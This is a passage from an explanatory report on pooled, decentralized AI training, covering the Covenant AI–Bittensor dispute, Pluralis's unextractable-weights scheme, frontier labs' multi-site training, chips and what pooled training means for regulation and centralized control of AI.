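One reading of these histories is that both companies tried pooled training and found that clusters work better. Prime Intellect's history fits this reading well. In the summer of 2025, the company had working software and a pool with more datacenter GPUs than the cluster it later used, and it had publicly promised another distributed run. It was as well placed as anyone to compare the two approaches, and it still chose the cluster for its most important model.

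The choice shows what was best for that company with the methods of 2025. Covenant AI and Pluralis later completed pre-training runs with techniques Prime Intellect had not used. Commercial reasons may also have mattered more than technical ones. Customers who pay to train a model on private business data want reliable machines and have good reason not to send that data to strangers. A cluster would suit them better even if pooled training were just as efficient.

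The other reading is that the companies kept their goal of open models and found a narrower use for pooled machines. This fits Nous reasonably well, at least up to Hermes 4.3. Prime Intellect also kept the goal and published INTELLECT-3 in full, but it seems to have dropped even the narrower use. RL was supposed to suit a crowd best, yet the company moved it to a cluster within seven months of launching INTELLECT-2.

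Prime Intellect and Nous built their recent work on models pre-trained by Alibaba, Z.ai, ByteDance and Nvidia, each of which is far larger or has much more computing power. This weakens the second reading, because the original aim was to make good open models without depending on such companies. If those companies stopped releasing new models, Prime Intellect and Nous could keep using the old weights, but these would soon fall behind. The best replacement that a crowd has pre-trained is Covenant-72B, and its abilities are years behind those of the models they use now.

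The same dependence doesn't support the first reading, though, because it continued after the switch to a cluster. At 40% of peak speed, INTELLECT-3's 512 GPUs could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, twice the total for Covenant-72B but only a ninth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A company with a cluster that size would also have needed somebody else's base model.

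## Arguments about power: would pooled training make AI less centralized?

Many supporters of pooled training care more about who controls AI than about benchmark scores. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training a strong model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it.
2. Those companies, and the governments with authority over them, can therefore decide which strong models exist and who may use them.
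3. If many small owners could train a strong model together, no single owner could stop the work or withhold the result.
4. Control over strong AI would then no longer rest with a few companies or governments.

The first two steps describe the frontier fairly well. In January 2026, Clark counted about five companies able to train a competitive model in any six-month period, and thought there might be ten in coming years. No university, government or independent group was training at that level. The steps are less accurate just below the frontier, where companies give away open models that are only months behind.

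Most of the difficulties are in the third step. It assumes that the people who supply the machines also control the training run, and that everyone can have the finished model. It also leaves out what the largest companies might do with the same methods.

### Clark's version of the argument

Clark qualifies this argument more than most. In the April 2025 Import AI, Clark pointed out that much of AI policy assumes very few organizations will train powerful systems. Pooled training could change this by letting "loose federations of organizations" combine their computing power, but only if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and economically valuable. Clark also predicted a pooled training run for a model with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was under way by then.

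In January 2026, Clark called decentralized training "a political technology" and wrote that although it might never match the frontier, "the closer it gets, the bigger the implications". In March, after Covenant AI had announced Covenant-72B, Clark set a stricter condition. Pooled training "needs to catch up" before it could shift the frontier from "compute singletons", such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to a larger federated collective. In Clark's view, Covenant-72B showed only that the method could produce models with "vague utility".

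If pooled training has to catch up with the frontier labs before it changes anything, Epoch AI's forecast means that it will probably change little this decade. If its influence grows as the gap narrows, a pool that stays years behind could still matter to a university or a small country that can't otherwise train a large model. The second condition is more plausible for organizations like these, which mainly want some capacity of their own. But a pool that lags by years has little influence on what the frontier labs build, so the first condition applies to Clark's larger claim about who defines the frontier.

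Clark's federations would also consist of organizations, not people with gaming PCs. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, already runs a small example called Project Tapestry, in which institutions train shared models without handing over their data. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* reports that four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together by exchanging only weights. The Alliance published this in September 2026 as "a first result, not a finished answer". Such a federation may have a better claim to shared control than an anonymous crowd, because its members know one another and can negotiate the rules in advance.

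### Who controls a pooled run?

Anyone with a suitable machine could apply to join Pluralis-8B, but every machine had to go through the Authorizer, a single program that Pluralis ran. Avraham and colleagues call it the "gatekeeper". It checked that each machine was running the approved software, assigned it to a stage of the model and limited how quickly others could join.

Pluralis didn't need to force anyone out, because the software on most machines that caused trouble shut itself down when it broke certain rules, for instance by using too much memory or producing invalid numbers. But Pluralis wrote those rules, and a machine that shut down had to go through the Authorizer again to rejoin. The company also ran the monitoring system and saved the checkpoints from which newcomers got their weights, so contributors' main leverage was that they could leave.

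Pluralis had good engineering reasons for some of this control. For example, it limited how quickly contributors could join because newcomers with outdated weights could disrupt the averaging. The company's stated goal is a protocol that works "with no central orchestration", and the participating machines already keep the run's records in a shared directory, so a later run could spread control more widely. In Pluralis-8B, however, one company could have refused any contributor or ended the run, and it supplied more than half of the computing power.

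Covenant-72B had no gatekeeper of this kind. According to Templar, a peer could join without approval by setting up its own online storage and posting the location and a reading key on the blockchain. The validator then decided whose updates went into the model and who earned rewards, so control lay in the scoring rules. Covenant AI wrote the scoring software and chose the model, the data and the schedule.

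The rewards came from Bittensor, the blockchain network on which the project ran. This gave the people who controlled Bittensor some power over the project too. A month after Covenant AI announced its model, it fell out with them over the extent of that power.

### Covenant AI and Bittensor

Bittensor hosts many projects, called subnets, and issues new tokens to them. Covenant AI ran three subnets, including the one that trained Covenant-72B. On April 9, 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare wrote that Bittensor had attracted people by promising that nobody controlled it, and called that promise "a lie".

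Three people, known as the triumvirate, jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves in practice controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of four specific actions against Covenant AI:

- suspending the flow of new tokens to its subnets
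- taking away its power to moderate its own community channels
- declaring its subnet infrastructure obsolete without its agreement
- selling large amounts of tokens at moments of conflict, to put the company under financial pressure

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves answered the specific charges the next day. He wrote that he could not suspend token payments. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because, he said, the subnets were not running and were set to destroy nearly all of their rewards. Such a sale reduces a subnet's share of new tokens no matter who the seller is, and Steeves said he had no privileges beyond those of other token holders.

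He also said the sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. On moderation, he said Dare had closed the channels himself. Steeves admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he called "genuine, honest criticism", but said he had later restored Dare's ability to do so. On the infrastructure charge, he wrote that he was "not even sure what this one means".

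On the tokens, both accounts could be largely true. Dare's project lost income after Steeves acted, and Steeves may have done only what another investor could have done. If so, Bittensor's ordinary rules allow a wealthy holder to cut a project's funding by selling tokens. When influence depends on how many tokens people own, a few people can have a great deal of control over a network even if no administrator has special powers.

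Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the triumvirate. Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day of Dare's announcement, offered some evidence for it. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders had signed within minutes and without public discussion.

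The number of upgrades is weak evidence by itself, since a project's lead developer would normally propose most of them. The speed of the signatures would be stronger evidence, because it suggests that the other two did not act as a check. Anyone should be able to look up the signatures on the blockchain, but establishing who controlled the machines is harder, and the site relied partly on anonymous whistleblowers.

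Other developers sided with Steeves, or at least with Bittensor. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes many statements from subnet owners rejecting Dare's account. These owners knew the network well, but their income depended on its reputation. Dare had a financial interest too. He sold about 37,000 of Bittensor's tokens, worth roughly $10.2 million, within hours of the announcement, according to BlockEden.xyz.

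### What became of the training

Steeves predicted that Covenant AI's departure would lead to the first subnets that "run headless", meaning without an owner in charge. BlockEden.xyz reports that miners, who supply the computing power, restarted all three subnets from Covenant AI's published code without a central operator. It sees the restart as evidence of the decentralization that Dare had disputed.

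However, the restarted training subnet did not last. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* describes its successor, Teutonic, as a complete rebuild by Steeves himself. It began on April 13, four days after Dare's announcement. Steeves boasted that Covenant AI had needed the subnet's whole existence to reach 72 billion parameters, whereas "we are going to train 1 Trillion". The model released that summer, Teutonic-I 10B, was far smaller.

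Teutonic also replaced pooled training with its contest between rival models. Under the rules at launch, the holder of the best model received all of the subnet's rewards. Entrants could use whatever hardware and methods they liked, which is more open in one respect than requiring eight B200s. But this favours those with the most skill and computing power, and it doesn't combine the work of many people who each own a little hardware.

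Bittensor changed its rules as well. On the evening of Dare's announcement, Steeves said the network would tie ownership of a subnet to how long its owners committed their tokens. A formal proposal followed on April 20. Owners would lock up tokens for months or years in return for a score that determined their voting power, and the score would decay unless they kept adding to the lock. BlockEden.xyz says Dare reportedly drafted this proposal before leaving. The change was live by late May, according to Victor. It makes sudden departures more costly, but it also gives more power to people who can afford to lock up large sums.

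Dare said that Covenant AI would continue training elsewhere and announce new projects soon, but Covenant AI does not seem to have published another pooled run since. The largest pooled pre-training project ended, at least on Bittensor, because of a dispute between two founders. The dozens of participants who supplied servers could not keep it going in the same form.

Covenant AI had released Covenant-72B and the code before the dispute, and people can still download and use both. Publishing them probably limited both founders' power more than the blockchain did, since neither founder could withdraw the model. A company that trained in its own datacenter and published the same things would have given the public the same protection.

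### A model that nobody can download

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pluralis, takes a different view of what contributors should get. It argues that large collaborations will not be economically feasible unless contributors can recover the cost of training, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars. The money would have to come from people who use the model. But if anyone can download the weights, anyone can offer the model to users without paying the people who trained it.

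Their solution is to prevent anyone from ever obtaining the full weights. The model exists only in pieces on the participants' machines, and users have to pay the network for access. The network shares the revenue among the contributors.

Splitting the model is not enough to achieve this, because a patient participant could leave and rejoin under new identities until they had copied every piece. Pluralis therefore keeps changing the pieces in ways that cancel out. Suppose *V* is the matrix of weights that produces one stage's output, and *U* is the matrix that receives it in the next stage. The network picks a random invertible matrix *T* and makes two replacements:

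V ← V T

U ← T⁻¹ U

Since V T T⁻¹ U = V U, the model as a whole works as before. The machines then delete *T*. If the matrices were single numbers, with V = 3, U = 5 and T = 2, the new values would be 6 and 2.5, and their product would still be 15. But somebody who copied V before the change and U after it would have 3 and 2.5, which gives 7.5. In a real model the matrices are huge, and a thief would have to guess the combined effect of many deleted *T* matrices.

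Long and colleagues tested this on two existing models with about half a billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed training by 1.6%. When the researchers tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched pieces, they needed at least 60% as much text as training a new one would take. A thief could therefore avoid some of the training, but would still have to do most of it.

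The protection depends on how many pieces there are. For a standard transformer, Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set as roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)ˢ,

where T is now the number of changes, p the attacker's share of all machines, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. If nearly every machine in the pool is in use, pR is about the number of the attacker's machines divided by the number of stages. An attacker with 7 machines in a 70-stage model would then have practically no chance, even over 100,000 changes. In a model with only 7 stages, like Pluralis-8B, three machines are enough to push 3pR above 1, and the formula no longer guarantees anything.

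Avraham and colleagues write that with Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights". That was true of the outside contributors to Pluralis-8B, who could not join the first or last stage. But Pluralis had its own machines in all seven stages, so the company could have assembled the whole model. The scheme prevents anyone from holding all the weights only if no operator has machines in every stage.

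A model trained this way would not be an open-weight model, even if thousands of people owned it. Nobody could run it on their own computer, examine its weights or adapt it without going through the network. Pluralis points out that the code and data could still be public, whereas most open models today have public weights and private data. Publishing the data would help researchers, but users would depend on the network for access much as they now depend on OpenAI.

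Shared ownership may still be worth having. A network owned by thousands of contributors might set fairer prices than a company with a few large shareholders, and it would spread the profits more widely. But somebody has to set the price, make the rules for users and divide the revenue, and the Bittensor dispute shows how hard it can be to tell who decides. If such a network broke up, its model could disappear with it, whereas Covenant-72B remained available after its makers left.

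A project can pay contributors and still publish the weights. Covenant AI did both, because Bittensor paid contributors in new tokens rather than in revenue from the model's users. The tokens had value only as long as investors wanted to buy them, so this source of money is unreliable. Governments, universities or donors could also pay for an open model. But advocates who want users to pay contributors have to give up the open weights that attracted many supporters to pooled training.

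### The same methods in the hands of large companies

Large companies can also use anything that makes it easier to train over long distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* expects them to remain in the lead partly because they can quickly adopt any innovation from the pools that works better than their own methods. It also suggests that training across several sites will help them get around limits on electricity, "reinforcing their dominance".

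Frontier labs have already begun training models across multiple datacenters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says in Transformer that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites. Google DeepMind and Meta have also published considerable research on decentralized methods. According to Epoch AI, they are interested because these methods let them reuse older hardware and keep training when machines fail.

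In Fair Observer, Brukhman mentions Google DeepMind's research as a sign that the objections to decentralized training are being overcome one by one. The research is good evidence that the methods work, but it is also evidence against the idea that they will weaken Google, since Google would be unlikely to develop them if they mainly helped its competitors.

It is less clear which side gains more. Epoch AI describes a company splitting a 10-gigawatt training run among ten 1-gigawatt sites, which gives it ten times the power it could get at one site. The average peer in Covenant-72B took part in a run about 17 times as large as its own server could have handled. In this comparison, the gains are of similar magnitude, so the methods would leave the gap between the largest companies and everyone else roughly unchanged.

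Pooled training would increase the number of organizations able to train a fairly large model. AI could become less centralized in the sense that many more developers would make useful models, while the same few companies kept the strongest ones. Advocates argue that pooled training would change who has the strongest models, but the evidence so far supports only an increase in the number of developers.

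### Chips and frontier training

Even a pool with no gatekeeper and no dominant owner would need chips, and very few companies make them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that expensive memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which puts them out of most people's reach. Export controls still work when training is spread out, because a run needs just as many chips. A government or manufacturer that decides who can buy chips therefore has some power over every pool.

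Vance-Law and Bligen reach a similar conclusion from a broader survey in the Decentralization Research Center's October 2026 report. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI, and describe nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but working alternatives exist everywhere else.

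This is useful evidence that alternatives are possible, but weaker evidence of how much power has shifted, because a working alternative may have few users. The people interviewed included the builders of the alternatives, and three of those builders, among them the Ethereum Foundation, wrote the case studies about their own projects.

The report found that alternatives need not match the frontier. A hospital that wants to keep its records private, or a government that wants a chatbot in a minority language, needs a model that is good enough and that nobody can take away. This kind of decentralization doesn't require a crowd to train a frontier model. But frontier models can give their owners advantages over everyone else, for instance in scientific research or computer security, and an alternative that is only good enough does little to limit that power.

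For most everyday needs, people can already use open models that companies trained in datacenters. Pooled training would matter more if those companies stopped releasing their weights, a possibility that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also raises. It would then be a fallback, though a poor one while pooled models lag by years.

### What pooled training could mean for regulation

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training happening in a few large datacenters. Governments know where these are and who owns them, so they can ask the owners for information or require them to follow safety rules. Epoch AI points out that pooled training limits what such rules can cover. Rules that work only through large datacenters cannot be relied on to reach models small enough for a crowd to train.

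That limit is now about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. A pool the size of Folding@home at its peak would raise it to roughly GPT-4's compute.

Some people see a danger in decentralization. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes the argument that governments should be able to shut down a model that behaves dangerously or is being misused. Open weights already make this harder, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized hardware, usually in datacenters whose owners can switch it off. A network with no central operator might have no comparable way to shut a model down, and nobody clearly accountable for it. According to the paper, developers of decentralized AI recognize this problem but have not solved it.

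Others see the lack of an off switch as a safeguard. If a government or a company can turn off a dangerous model, it can also turn off one it merely dislikes, or keep the best models for itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists this protection among the possible benefits of decentralized training. Cheap, collectively owned models could help prevent people and whole countries from losing economic and political influence. Participants could also train on private data without giving it to a central company. The paper takes no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall.

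Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about regulation were overstated, because so few companies own enough computing power for a frontier model. The article concluded that distributed training would have few policy implications for now, but that this might change if reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, became a larger part of training. Erdil called that prospect highly uncertain.

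The completed runs support the view that pooled training is not yet a serious problem for regulators. Their organizers announced them publicly, and most of the computing took place in datacenters. Each run also had an identifiable company in charge that regulators could have questioned, such as Pluralis for Pluralis-8B. This central control reassures people who worry about training with no one in charge, but disappoints those who hoped for it.

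A pool that stays years behind the frontier is not much of a threat if the worry is that attackers will have better AI than defenders. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI lags well behind and good enough defences exist. But if a model with a certain ability is dangerous in anybody's hands, the lag only delays the problem, because better methods let a pool of fixed size train a more capable model each year.

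Anyone can already download company-made open models that are far more capable than Covenant-72B, so for now pooled training adds little to either the spread of dangerous abilities or the protection against concentrated power. Both effects would grow if companies stopped publishing their weights while pooled models kept improving.
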